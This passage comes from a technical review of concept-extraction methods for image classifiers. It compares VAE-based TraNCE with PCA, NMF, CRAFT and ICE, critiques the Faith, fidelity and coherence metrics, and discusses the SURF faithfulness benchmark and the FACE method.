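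For two latents whose columns have cosine similarity *c*, extending the formula to more channels than latents gives a penalty of −½ ln(1 − *c*²). Fur and grass have a cosine of 0.2, so the penalty for keeping them separate is about 0.02 nats per activation. At a cosine of 0.8, it would be 0.51 nats. This suggests that a VAE might keep fur and grass separate but would be less likely to separate concepts with a cosine of 0.8.

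Orthogonality is not quite enough to make the true factors the only solution. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) shows that independent factors can be fully recovered, except for their order and scale, if the decoder is a conformal map, which preserves angles locally, and at most one factor is Gaussian. For the broader class of decoders whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns, the guarantee is only local, so it rules out small distortions of the true solution but not every alternative.

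To close this gap, Allen also requires that the amount by which the decoder stretches the data along one latent not depend on the values of the other latents. Allen proves that a decoder disentangles independent factors if and only if it meets both this condition and the orthogonality condition. If the process that generated the data also meets both, a VAE that matches the data's distribution recovers the factors up to order and sign, barring certain ties. But VAE training encourages the extra condition only approximately.

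In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer go further and drop the assumption that the factors are independent. They require orthogonal columns, a technical condition on how the latents interact, and factors with limited ranges that can occur in every combination. Under these conditions, they prove that the factors can be recovered up to order and a rescaling of each one. They also tested whether the diagonal posterior matters by replacing it with a much more flexible distribution in an otherwise identical *β*-VAE. They measured disentanglement with the mutual information gap, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when only one latent carries information about each factor. It fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, a set of simple coloured scenes. The results varied a lot between runs, but four other measures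 fell too.

Zietlow and colleagues had already shown that such success can be fragile. They trained a network to make small changes to every image in a dataset so that a mixed-up code became easier to decode than a disentangled one, while the true factors stayed the same. On 3DShapes, these changes cut the *β*-VAE's score from 0.60 to 0.09, whereas with random noise of the same maximum size it scored 0.66. A method that uses the order of images in time instead of a VAE loss was unaffected, scoring 0.44 before the changes and 0.47 after. The VAE had apparently succeeded on the original images because the factors happened to line up with the local variance.

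The value of individual VAE axes for concept extraction therefore depends on whether a classifier's concepts fit these assumptions, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. If a layer represents more concepts than it has channels, their directions can't all be at right angles. The requirement that every combination of concepts can occur is also hard to meet when analysts work with one class at a time, because some concepts, like the asphalt under police vans, are in almost every image.

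Simon and colleagues would answer that orthogonal effects are part of what makes something a separate concept. That is more plausible for effects on an image than for effects on a layer's channels. A bird's wing and its head occupy different pixels, but a network may use many of the same channels for both. Leemann and colleagues therefore use the network's gradients to find directions in a layer that correspond to separate or orthogonal changes in the image, while allowing the directions themselves to meet at any angle. A VAE trained only on activations has no access to the image, so its orthogonal effects are patterns of change in the channel values.

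### Structure that PCA cannot see

The case for non-linear methods doesn't rest on right angles. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so it misses anything that leaves no trace there. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, construct a case where this can be proved. Each data point is

*x* = *λu* + *S*(*νv* + noise)

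where *u* and *v* are fixed directions, almost exactly at right angles, and *λ* and *ν* are hidden numbers that differ from point to point. The noise has variance 1 in every direction. The matrix *S* shrinks the data along *v* until the variance there is also 1, so *v* doesn't stand out.

In the main example, *λ* follows a standard normal distribution and completely determines *ν*. If *λ* is within about 0.67 of zero, which happens half the time, *ν* is −√2; otherwise it is +√2. Because *ν* takes the same value for *λ* and −*λ*, the correlation between *λ* and *ν* is zero. The covariance matrix then has a variance of 2 along *u* and 1 in every other direction, including *v*. PCA finds *u* if it has enough data, but it can't find *v* however much data it has.

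The competing method is about the smallest non-linear autoencoder possible. It has one unit with a direction *w*, and it rebuilds *x* as *w* · *σ*(*s*), where *s* is the dot product of *w* and *x*, and *σ* is a fixed function. If *w* has length 1, the squared error is

‖*x*‖² + *σ*(*s*)² − 2*sσ*(*s*)

With *σ*(*s*) = *s*, the error is ‖*x*‖² − *s*², so the best *w* is the direction of greatest variance, as in PCA. With a ReLU, the error is the same when *s* is positive but ‖*x*‖² when *s* is negative, so only positive scores reduce it.

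Tilting *w* slightly from *u* towards *v* raises the score when *λ* is far from zero, because *ν* is positive there. Large positive scores get larger, and large negative scores move closer to zero. For PCA these effects cancel. The ReLU autoencoder loses nothing from the change in negative scores, and its gain from the large positive scores outweighs a small loss where *λ* is near zero. Training therefore moves *w* towards *v*.

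Conde Mendes and colleagues prove that small departures from a random starting direction grow in this way, and they use methods from statistical physics to predict the final solution. Simulations with 2,000-dimensional data closely matched the predictions. Whether the autoencoder finds *v* depends on the choice of *σ*. Tanh treats positive and negative scores symmetrically, so it misses *v* in this example, but it can find *v* when *ν* is related to the cube of *λ* instead of the square. ReLU can fail in the cubic case. The non-linear autoencoders also needed more data than PCA to begin detecting *u*.

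The non-linear autoencoder finds more of the structure but has a higher reconstruction error, both on the training data and on new data. Its error must be higher because the score *s* itself gives the best reconstruction of a point along any direction *w*, and any other *σ*(*s*) adds error. To measure the benefit, Conde Mendes and colleagues used the learned direction to predict which side of zero each point falls on along *v*. PCA's direction did no better than chance, while the ReLU autoencoder's error was substantially lower. With enough data, ReLU also beat ELU, a similar function, on this task, although ReLU's reconstruction error was higher.

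Choosing between PCA and a non-linear method by reconstruction error alone would lead to the wrong choice here. But the result supports VAEs only indirectly. The autoencoder in this model has no random codes and no KL penalty, and it rebuilds each point as a weight times a fixed direction. It is therefore a linear decomposition with a non-linear encoder, like NMF or an SAE, and its advantage over PCA comes entirely from the encoding. This fits Fel and colleagues' suspicion that non-linear encoding helps find concepts, but it is not evidence that a non-linear decoder helps.

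The model also has only one unit, whose direction is partly aligned with both *u* and *v*. It detects the hidden structure but doesn't separate *u* from *v*, so its highest-scoring examples would show a mixture of the two. Conde Mendes and colleagues leave autoencoders with several units as an open problem.

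## What happened when a VAE replaced PCA and NMF on image classifiers?

Conde Mendes and colleagues worked with artificial data and a single unit, so their results don't show whether replacing PCA or NMF with a VAE helps on a trained classifier. Akpudo and colleagues tested this with TraNCE, which they posted as a preprint on 26 March 2025. In their main comparison, the VAE preserved the network's output slightly better than PCA and about as well as the better of two NMF methods. But in other figures from the same paper, the VAE did slightly worse than the other methods, and they did not ask people to judge the units.

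### The case against weighted sums

Akpudo and colleagues argue that PCA's perpendicular directions can't follow the activations if these lie on a curved surface, and they regard its negative scores as invalid. NMF avoids negative scores, but they consider its weighted sums too simple for classes that differ only in fine detail. They also object to NMF's random starting values, and say linear reducers can be unstable when the activations change slightly.

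The complaint about stability applies more to PCA than to NMF. NMF's units changed much less than PCA's in the refitting test described earlier, and *Sparks of Explainability* warns that PCA's instability could undermine confidence in its concepts. A VAE isn't obviously more stable than either, because its training starts from random weights and adds random noise to every code. The comparison tables for TraNCE don't include a stability score.

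If a VAE with 32 latents reconstructed new activations more accurately than PCA with 32 directions, that would be good evidence that the activations lie on a curved surface. The comparison tables don't contain reconstruction errors, only scores based on the network's output. Akpudo and colleagues write that they "prove" a valid decomposition should be non-linear, but they base this on small differences in those scores.

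The images are also a weak test of the argument about fine detail. All the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, and the main comparison uses two dog breeds, Kelpies and Chihuahuas, and two kinds of bird, macaws and eagles. The birds in particular are easy to tell apart. The CUB bird images that Zhang and colleagues used to test ICE would have been a better test of the argument.

### From activation to heatmap

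TraNCE prepares the data as ICE does, taking one class at a time and cutting the network at the last block of layers. Akpudo and colleagues did this for six networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, three wider relatives of ResNet, and Inception-V3. They then normalised the table and trained a separate VAE for each class.

If a layer has *c* channels and the analyst wants *c*′ units, the encoder's layers have widths *c*, *c*/2, *c*/4 and *c*′, and the decoder's have the same widths in reverse. For ResNet-50 with 32 units, the encoder reduces each activation from 2,048 numbers to 1,024, then 512, then 32. Training ran for up to 100 iterations in batches of 16, and the version with the lowest loss was kept.

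If each layer connects fully to the next, the two networks have about 5.3 million weights. PCA or NMF with 32 units uses 65,536 numbers for its directions, about 80 times fewer. Akpudo and colleagues accept the extra computation in exchange for better explanations, and point out that an analyst can save a trained VAE and reuse it on new images.

To show where a unit appears, ICE highlights the positions above a cut-off. Someone has to choose that cut-off, so TraNCE colours the whole map of scores instead, using grey for weak scores, blue for moderate ones and red for strong ones. To smooth the transitions, it multiplies each score by a Bessel function, a type of wave-like function that physicists use for problems such as heat flow in a cylinder:

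*J*ᵥ(*x*) = Σ (−1)ʳ / (*r*! (*v* + *r*)!) · (*x*/2)ᵛ⁺²ʳ, summed over *r* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *v* is the order of the function, and Akpudo and colleagues illustrate orders 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying the scores by this function could distort the map. With order 0, a score of *x* becomes *x* · *J*₀(*x*), which rises until *x* is about 1.26, falls to zero at about 2.40 and then turns negative. Unless the program first scales the scores to a small range, a position with a high score could look weaker than one with a moderate score. If a latent's codes followed the standard normal prior, about one in ten would be above 1.26.

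Five training images, called prototypes, illustrate each unit. ICE uses the highest-scoring images, which may all look alike. TraNCE selects them with MMD-critic, an existing algorithm that looks for a small set of examples that represents a larger one. The algorithm measures the mismatch between the two sets by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a similarity function *k*:

MMD² = average *k* within the full set − 2 × average *k* between the sets + average *k* within the small set

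The second term rewards prototypes that resemble many of the images, and the third discourages choosing near-copies of the same image.

### Which vector is the concept?

With PCA and NMF, the concept vector is the unit's direction, but a non-linear decoder has no single direction for each latent. Akpudo and colleagues nevertheless describe the concept activation vectors as a single weight matrix *W*, with one row of *c* numbers for each unit. They write the codes as *z* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*), where *a* is an activation and *b* is a constant offset, and give the explainer's result as approximately *zW*.

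These formulas don't match the trained network. For ResNet-50, *W* would have to be 32 × 2,048, but the encoder's three weight matrices are 1,024 × 2,048, 512 × 1,024 and 32 × 512. Their product would have the right shape, but it would reproduce the encoder only if there were no non-linear steps between the layers. Also, *zW* is a weighted sum of fixed directions, the kind of reconstruction TraNCE is supposed to replace.

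This matters for the importance scores. TraNCE calculates a weight, which is how fast the class score rises as the activation moves along a row of *W*, and multiplies it by the activation's similarity to that row. (Elsewhere, the paper defines a unit's contribution as the weight times the classifier's own weights.) But the decoder determines which way the rebuilt activation moves when a latent is raised, and that direction may not match the row of *W*. The fidelity test uses the decoder, so high fidelity is not evidence that the vectors in *W* or the importances based on them are right. A safer method would be to raise each latent slightly, decode the result and record the change in the class score.

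The ReLU is also an odd fit with a standard normal prior, under which half of all code values are negative. If the program applies the ReLU after adding the noise, the two are compatible, because the ReLU is then the first step of the decoder. A latent could also be off for some activations. With a mean of −2 and a variance of 1, for example, it would be zero after the ReLU 98% of the time and would add 2 nats to the KL term. But if the program applies the ReLU to the mean before adding the noise, a latent that is in use can't match the prior, because its means are never negative. The paper's formulas are compatible with either version.

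In both versions of TraNCE, as in NMF, scores can't be negative. Even if TraNCE's units turned out to be clearer than PCA's, the non-negative scores could be the reason, and the curved decoder might have contributed little.

### Coherence and the Faith score

Akpudo and colleagues also argue that fidelity is not enough to judge an explanation, because an explainer can be accurate on average without being consistent. In *Coherentice* (2024), Akpudo, Gao and colleagues had already added a second measure, Coherence, to ICE and concluded that it was more reliable than fidelity. TraNCE averages fidelity and Coherence into a Faith score.

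The paper gives ICE's formula for relative score error as its measure of fidelity, so a perfect explainer would score 0. In the results, however, higher scores are better, so the reported figures are presumably 1 minus this error. A fidelity of 98% would then mean that the output was off by about 2%.

Coherence comes from signal processing, where engineers use it to measure how closely two signals are related at each frequency. The subscripts in the printed formula are wrong, but the derivation leads to the standard definition:

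*γ*²(*s*) = |*G*₁₂(*s*)|² / (*G*₁₁(*s*) · *G*₂₂(*s*))

At frequency *s*, *G*₁₁ and *G*₂₂ are the strengths of the two signals, here the network's original outputs and its outputs on the rebuilt activations. *G*₁₂ measures how consistently the signals vary together. SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, computes coherence with the same formula.

The Faith score is then (fidelity + Coherence)/2.

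Coherence ignores errors of scale, so it can't detect the shrinkage that a VAE's penalty can cause. Suppose the network gives four images class scores of 10, 12, 14 and 20, and the rebuilt activations give 5, 6, 7 and 10. The fidelity is 50%, but the Coherence is 100%, so the Faith score is 75%. Reversing the sign of every score from the rebuilt activations would also leave Coherence at 100%.

It also depends on choices unrelated to the classifier. Predictions have no natural order like the time order of a recording, so a "frequency" only describes how quickly the scores rise and fall along an arbitrary list. To estimate coherence, a program normally splits the list into segments and averages over them, but the definition of the Faith score doesn't specify how many segments to use. With one segment, the result is 100% for any two lists. For unrelated random lists, it averages about 25% with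 four separate segments and 10% with ten.

Akpudo and colleagues call an explainer coherent if its prototypes match the distinctive regions of the image. But their formula uses only two lists of outputs, not prototypes or image regions. It can't show that a unit picks out the same thing each time, which is probably what most readers would take "consistent concepts" to mean.

### The main comparison

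Akpudo and colleagues compared TraNCE with ACE, CRAFT and two versions of ICE, using 32 units. The table gives fidelity in per cent, where higher is better.

| Network and class | TraNCE (VAE) | CRAFT (NMF) | ICE with PCA | ICE with NMF | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, kelpie | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 91.1 |
| ResNet-50, Chihuahua | 98.4 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 94.3 | 90.3 |
| ResNet-50, macaw | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 90.4 |
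| ResNet-50, eagle | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 96.8 | 92.5 |
| Inception-V3, kelpie | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 90.6 |
| Inception-V3, Chihuahua | 98.7 | 98.4 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 86.3 |
| Inception-V3, macaw | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 93.3 | 87.8 |
| Inception-V3, eagle | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Mean | 98.2 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 95.1 | 90.4 |

The VAE beat PCA in seven of the eight cases. The average gap is only 0.7 percentage points, but that is large relative to the error, which falls from 2.5% to 1.8%. This would be a real improvement if it held up across many classes.

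The VAE beat CRAFT in five cases out of eight, by an average of 0.1 points. If the two methods were equally good, the VAE would do at least this well 36% of the time. On ResNet-50 alone, CRAFT was slightly ahead, with 98.3% against the VAE's 98.2%.

CRAFT and the NMF version of ICE differ by 3 points, about 30 times the gap between the VAE and CRAFT, although both use NMF. A likely reason is that CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions before factorising them. NMF then fits the averages directly, and the last step of these classifiers uses only those averages. ICE fits every position separately, so it partly fits details that averaging would remove. Whether the table's rows are crop averages or single positions apparently matters far more here than whether a VAE or NMF compresses them. Comparing the VAE only with ICE's NMF would make the non-linear decoder seem responsible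 for a 3-point gain.

Coherence barely distinguishes the methods. Across both networks and all four classes, every method scored between 98% and 100%, or between 99.4% and 100% if ACE is excluded. The Faith score averages coherence with fidelity, which nearly halves the differences between methods. The VAE's average Faith score is 99.1%, compared with 98.9% for CRAFT, 98.7% for ICE with PCA and 97.4% for ICE with NMF.

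Akpudo and colleagues also scored 13 methods, such as Grad-CAM, that rate pixels or other individual features, and most scored much lower. They concede that this comparison may be futile, and heatmap methods were never designed to reproduce a network's output.

### Different scores for the same classes

The paper gives Faith scores for the VAE in the worked examples, the main comparison and a later table about duplicate units. Four combinations of network and class appear in all three, but the scores differ. The last column shows the best score by any other method in the main comparison.

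| Network and class | Worked example | Main comparison | Later table | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, kelpie | 96.9% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 98.7% (CRAFT) |
| ResNet-50, Chihuahua | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% (CRAFT) |
| Inception-V3, macaw | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.0% (ICE with PCA) |
| Inception-V3, eagle | 96.7% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.3% (ICE with PCA) |

In all four cases, the VAE wins with the score from the main comparison and loses with either of the other two scores. Fidelity differs even more between the worked example and the main comparison. It is 94% and 97.9% for the kelpie, and 94.6% and 99.2% for the eagle.

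The worked examples accompany explanations of single images, so their scores may come from different test data, and the later table may come from newly trained VAEs. Either could explain the discrepancy. But if ordinary variation between tests can change the score by 0.3 to 2.9 points, a lead of 0.2 or 0.3 points is not evidence that the VAE is better.

The scores in the worked examples and the later table come with a margin, such as 96.9 ± 3%. In the worked examples, the margin is roughly half the gap between Coherence and fidelity, which were 99.9% and 94% for the kelpie. The margins therefore don't show how much the scores would change if someone retrained the VAE.

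The later table also covers classes missing from the main comparison, and the VAE did worse on several of them. On Inception-V3, its Faith scores for birdhouse, indigo bunting, cassette and sunglasses were between 91.2% and 93.1%, compared with 97.9% to 99.0% for the four classes in the main comparison. Akpudo and colleagues found that Coherence was consistently higher than fidelity, so fidelity on these four classes was presumably below 93%. They give no PCA or NMF scores for these classes. A comparison would probably be most informative here, because a method can't gain much when the other methods already score 98%.

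They suggest that low fidelity scores for a class reflect the classifier's own difficulty with that class. This doesn't follow from the definition of fidelity, which compares the rebuilt output with the original output, so an explainer can score perfectly by reproducing a wrong prediction.

Some entries look like copying errors. Macaw and tiger cat have identical Faith scores and margins on all six networks, and on ResNet-50, ACE has the same scores as SHAP, which scores individual features, for three of the four classes. These matches are a reason to be careful with differences of a few tenths of a point, though they don't show that the VAE's own results are wrong.

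### Distorted images and duplicate units

Akpudo and colleagues tested TraNCE on images that they had distorted in three ways, always with 32 units:

- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5
- warping with a displacement of 50, 100 or 200
- rotation by 45°, 90° or 180°

Noise lowered the Faith scores, the units' weights and their similarity to the prototypes. Rotation changed little. Warping reduced the Faith score by less than 5%, but it could produce ambiguous units and prototypes that didn't belong to them.

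The TraNCE paper concludes that its method passes these sanity checks because the explanations get worse as the images do. Without the same tests on PCA and NMF, the results can't show that a VAE is more robust than either. The warping result is also evidence against the Faith score, which stayed high even though the units had become harder to interpret.

In another experiment, they varied the number of units from 8 to 32 and moved the cut to earlier layers. Extra units raised the Faith score only slightly, and earlier layers gave lower scores. After an earlier cut, the network still has non-linear steps left, so errors in the rebuilt activations can affect its output in more complicated ways. It would have been useful to know whether PCA and NMF lost more than the VAE at these layers.

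Ordinary images also produced some confusing units. On Inception-V3, TraNCE found a "feathers" unit for eagles and macaws, with prototypes from both classes. Akpudo and colleagues ask whose feathers it had found. They also found units with the same prototypes and units they could not interpret.

To see how common the problem was, the researchers counted "contrasting" units for nine classes on each of the six networks, using a threshold of 0.5 on the standard deviation of the units' weights. Between 15 and 24 of the 32 units counted as contrasting, with an average of about 19. The researchers describe the rest as duplicated, ambiguous or complex, so roughly a quarter to a half of the units may be of little use to someone trying to understand the classifier.

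This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the new heatmaps reduce duplication. A different colour scheme doesn't change what two units represent, though it can make them easier to compare. The count is also only a rough guide, because it is based on the units' weights and not on whether two units respond to the same part of an image. There is no equivalent count for PCA or NMF, so it can't show whether the VAE produces more duplicates than they do.

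Posterior collapse could explain some of the weak units, because a collapsed latent still counts as one of the 32. Measuring each latent's average KL would distinguish collapsed latents from duplicate ones. Weakening the KL penalty could fix collapse, but duplicates might need a different training objective. Akpudo and colleagues propose merging duplicates or building a preference for contrast into the method, and they stress that this work is at an early stage.

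### What the experiments left out

The paper's main claim is that a VAE finds more meaningful concepts, but it includes no study with participants. Akpudo and colleagues see the Faith score partly as a way to rely less on human judgement. In the ICE study, however, PCA had higher fidelity than NMF, but people recognised NMF's units far more often, so a small lead in fidelity gives no reason to expect clearer units. ICE's matching task would be a natural next test, since it already has published results for PCA, NMF and k-means.

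They also did not measure the smoothness of the latent space, although they count it among the VAE's advantages. The smooth colours in the heatmaps come instead from the Bessel function, which TraNCE could apply equally well to NMF scores.

Akpudo and colleagues also acknowledge that a VAE is sensitive to its settings, especially the number of latents, so using one well takes some expertise. They don't know whether TraNCE would suit transformers, which have replaced CNNs in many vision systems.

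Other researchers would need the code to sort out the conflicting scores. In June 2026, Akpudo and colleagues' public repository had eight commits and no formal release, and they asked visitors to be patient while they cleaned it up. There is no sign so far of a journal version or an independent replication. *FACE*, which came out seven months after TraNCE, kept both NMF and CRAFT's method of ranking units, citing their record of finding interpretable concepts.

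## Does matching the network's output show that the units are faithful?

Most of the evidence for TraNCE and for many competing methods consists of fidelity scores. Whether a high score means that the network uses the units depends on what the classifier does with an activation, which is easy to work out at the last layer.

### What fidelity measures at the last layer

In ResNet-50, a class score depends only on the average activation over the 49 positions, *ā*. If *w* is the class's list of weights and *b* is a constant, the score is

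*y* = *w* · *ā* + *b*

Now replace the activation at each position with its reconstruction, and call the difference between the two the residual. The constant cancels, so the error in the class score is

*y* − *ŷ* = *w* · *r̄*

where *r̄* is the average of the residuals over all positions. The reconstruction error is different, because it squares each residual before averaging. Large residuals can therefore leave the score unchanged if they cancel out across positions, or if their average is at right angles to *w*.

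Suppose an image has just two positions, one with fur, (2, 0, 1), and one with grass, (0, 2, 1). If a method rebuilds both as (1, 1, 1), the residuals are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The squared error at each position is 2, or 40% of the activation's squared length. But the residuals average to zero, so every class score is exactly right, whatever the weights. A single unit pointing along (1, 1, 1) could produce this reconstruction, so it would have perfect fidelity on this image without distinguishing fur from grass. Its class scores could be wrong on images with more fur than grass, so testing on a varied set of images gives some protection.

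Residuals can leave the score unchanged even when they don't cancel across positions. With weights of (1, −1, 0), a residual of (1, 1, 0) at every position has the same squared error of 2 and no effect on the score. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channel weights for each of its 1,000 classes, so errors in at least 1,048 independent directions don't affect any class score. In other directions, small errors can change the score a lot. With weights of (10, −10, 0), a residual of (0.1, −0.1, 0) at every position has a squared error of 0.02 but changes the score by 2.

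The formula also doesn't depend on how a method divides the rebuilt activation into units. The changes of axes described earlier, such as rotating a VAE's latent space, don't change the reconstruction, so they don't change the fidelity either. High fidelity therefore can't show that the units are the right ones, although low fidelity is a warning that they leave out something the classifier needs.

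### Calculating the score from what people see

An explanation usually shows people a few units and the importance of each. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that an explanation is faithful only if this information is enough to reproduce the network's output. ICE's fidelity test instead turns the unit scores back into thousands of channel values and runs the classifier on them, which nobody could do in their head. The test ignores the stated importances, so wrong ones can't lower the result. It also checks only the correct class or the top class, so it misses errors in the scores for other classes.

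Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which calculates each class score directly from the units:

*ŷ* = *α*₁*u*₁ + … + *α*ₖ*u*ₖ + *b*

Here *u* is a unit's score in the image and *α* is its stated importance for the class. Two errors measure how far the result is from the network's output. The score error is the average of |*y* − *ŷ*| over all images and classes. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences after the scores are converted to class probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1.

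The score error and the probability error can differ a lot. Suppose a network with 101 classes gives one class a score of 8 and the others 0, so the top class has a probability of about 97%. If the calculated scores are ten times too small, the average score error is only 0.07, but the top class's probability falls to about 2%, an error of 0.95. The top class stays the same, so a test of top-class agreement would not detect the error.

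To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja began with an explanation that is correct by construction. It has one unit for each class. The unit's direction is the class's weight vector scaled to length 1, and its importance is the vector's original length. They then randomised the importances, and finally the directions too. A good measure should give the randomised explanations worse scores than the correct one.

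They retrained a ResNet-50 to sort the Caltech-101 photographs into 101 classes and used it to test three measures: ICE's, SURF, and one from an earlier method, ConceptSHAP, which trains a two-layer neural network to turn the unit scores into activations. Each cell gives the top-class agreement followed by the probability error.

| Explanation | ICE's measure | Trained decoder | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
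| Correct | 100% / 0.000 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 100% / 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% / 0.000 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.5% / 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3% / 0.882 | 97.6% / 0.125 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

ICE's measure still gives a perfect result when the importances are random, because it never uses them. It does detect random directions, so it has some use as a test of the reconstruction. The trained decoder is more worrying, because it matched the network's top class 97.6% of the time using random directions. It matched only 9.0% of the time using the correct explanation, which suggests that it was also hard to train, and a version trained with a different loss reached only about 6% in every row. The exact figures may therefore not mean much, but they show that a trained decoder can sometimes recover the prediction from units that represent nothing.

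SURF passes this check, but it doesn't test whether units are meaningful. The correct explanation in the table only restates the classifier's weights. Saying that an image scored highly for "dog" because it matched the dog direction is perfectly faithful but almost useless. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend using SURF alongside a test of interpretability.

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) give a practical example of this problem in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They studied classifiers that, like SURF, multiply concept scores by fixed weights. The concepts that these classifiers ranked as most important for a bird photograph were often not in the photograph.

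### How seven methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five units per class. Four of these methods did not appear in the earlier comparisons. CDISCO is based on the SVD and is closely related to PCA. ConceptSHAP searches for directions that preserve the network's accuracy. MCD represents each concept by a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction, and HU-MCD does the same with units found from image segments. The SAE had 505 units, shared by all the classes, with five active at a time.

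| Method | Score error | Probability error | Top-class agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE (NMF) | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT (NMF) | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. ICE's top class almost always matches the network's, but its probability error is more than three times the SAE's.

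One of Kumar and Ahuja's explanations is that most of the methods find units separately for each class. To calculate the "saw" score for a picture of a dog, SURF uses units that the method found in pictures of saws, which may describe dogs badly. Someone could reasonably ignore errors in the other classes' scores if they only want to know why dogs get a high dog score, but not if they want to know why the network chose "dog" over "wolf". The SAE avoids the problem by sharing its units across classes, which may account for part of its lead. Kumar and Ahuja's other explanation is that most methods don't require the displayed units to account for the whole class score. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for it only by adding a remainder that has no interpretation.

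The stated importances probably also cause some of the error. CRAFT's probability error is 0.878, nearly the same as the 0.883 for random explanations, even though CRAFT's explanations usually identify the right class. We would expect this if its scores were much too small, as in the tenfold example. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which measure shares of variance, so there is no reason they should work as multipliers. Rescaling them might reduce the error considerably without changing any units.

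Similarly, if ICE's importances were the units' actual effects on the class score (*v*·*w* for a unit with direction *v*), SURF would give exactly the same class score as rebuilding the activation and rerunning the classifier. But Kumar and Ahuja calculated them with TCAV, according to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. If they used the TCAV score itself, which is the share of images for which a unit's effect is positive, every importance would be 0 or 1, because a unit's effect at the last layer is the same for every image. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that people can't calculate the network's output from these explanations, but weaker evidence that NMF finds the wrong directions.

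Adding more units didn't reliably reduce the error. The errors of ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP fell only slightly or rose, while those of MCD and HU-MCD fell steadily before levelling off. The SAE also had the lowest errors on two other networks, although on one, VGG11, its probability error was 0.567, not much lower than ICE's 0.616. On InceptionV3, ICE's top-class agreement fell to 50.3%.

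### What the decoder hides in a VAE

Kumar and Ahuja did not test a VAE, but their argument applies more strongly to VAEs than to NMF. With NMF, each unit's effect on a class score at the last layer is a single number that doesn't depend on the other units. With the layer widths that Akpudo and colleagues describe for TraNCE, the VAE decoder for 32 latents has about 2.6 million weights, and the fidelity score depends on all of them.

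Someone who checks only whether the outputs match could miss that a single latent represents two concepts, as in the earlier example of a decoder that follows a bend. The latent there represents fur when positive and grass when negative, and the decoder rebuilds four activations exactly. Suppose a class such as "sheep" has weights of (1, 1, 0), so that fur and grass both raise its score. If the constant is zero, codes of 1, 2, −1 and −2 give class scores of 2, 4, 2 and 4.

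Fidelity is perfect, but raising the latent increases the score where there is fur and decreases it where there is grass, so its importance averaged over the four activations is zero. The best linear prediction of the score from the code would be 3 every time. Someone who saw only the latent and its importance would conclude that it didn't matter, although it completely determines the score. NMF would use separate units for fur and grass, each with an importance of 2, and their contributions would add up to the right score for all four activations.

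To test how much of a VAE's fidelity comes from the decoder, an experimenter could replace the trained encoder with random directions, retrain only the decoder and measure fidelity again. If fidelity hardly changed, it would be poor evidence that the VAE's units are faithful. PCA and NMF need the same control, but they reconstruct activations with a weighted sum, which can compensate much less for a fixed set of random directions.

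Supporters of VAEs could reply that a network may itself use features non-linearly. For example, a layer might represent the angle of a dog's head along a curve, so that the class score rises and then falls as the head turns. A latent that follows this curve could describe the network better than any single direction, but it would do poorly on SURF. The explanation would then be accurate but harder to summarise. An analyst could plot the class score against the value of one latent, but this becomes much less practical if each latent's effect depends on the values of 31 others.

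This reply is stronger at earlier layers, where the network still has non-linear steps ahead. SURF doesn't apply at those layers because the class scores aren't a fixed weighted sum of the activations, and Kumar and Ahuja leave this case to future work. *FaCT* avoids the problem by building a different network, in which each concept's contribution to the class score can be traced from any layer. The method explains this new classifier exactly, but it can't explain one already in use.

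### Adding the network's predictions to NMF

FACE takes a less drastic approach than a non-linear decoder. It keeps NMF's non-negative weighted sum but adds a second term to the quantity it minimises:

½‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖² + *λ* · KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

*p* and *q* are the network's class probabilities for the original and rebuilt activations, and *λ* weights the second term. A VAE's loss also includes a KL divergence, but this one compares predictions instead of codes. A low KL divergence guarantees similar predictions, because the absolute differences between the probabilities sum to at most √(2 · KL).

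*FACE* reports results for ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and CelebA (faces), using 25 units per class. Each cell gives the reconstruction error followed by the KL divergence on a ResNet-34. Lower is better for both.

| Method | ImageNet | COCO | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 / 0.359 | 0.308 / 0.596 | 0.148 / 0.212 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 / 0.240 | 0.457 / 0.600 | 0.498 / 0.110 |
| FACE | 0.497 / 0.220 | 0.462 / 0.458 | 0.375 / 0.021 |

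ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately on all three datasets, but FACE preserved the predictions best. The same was true on MobileNetV2. Top-class agreement also differed sharply for some classes. For example, the network recognised all the test images of trains both originally and from FACE's reconstructions, but only 40% of them from CRAFT's.

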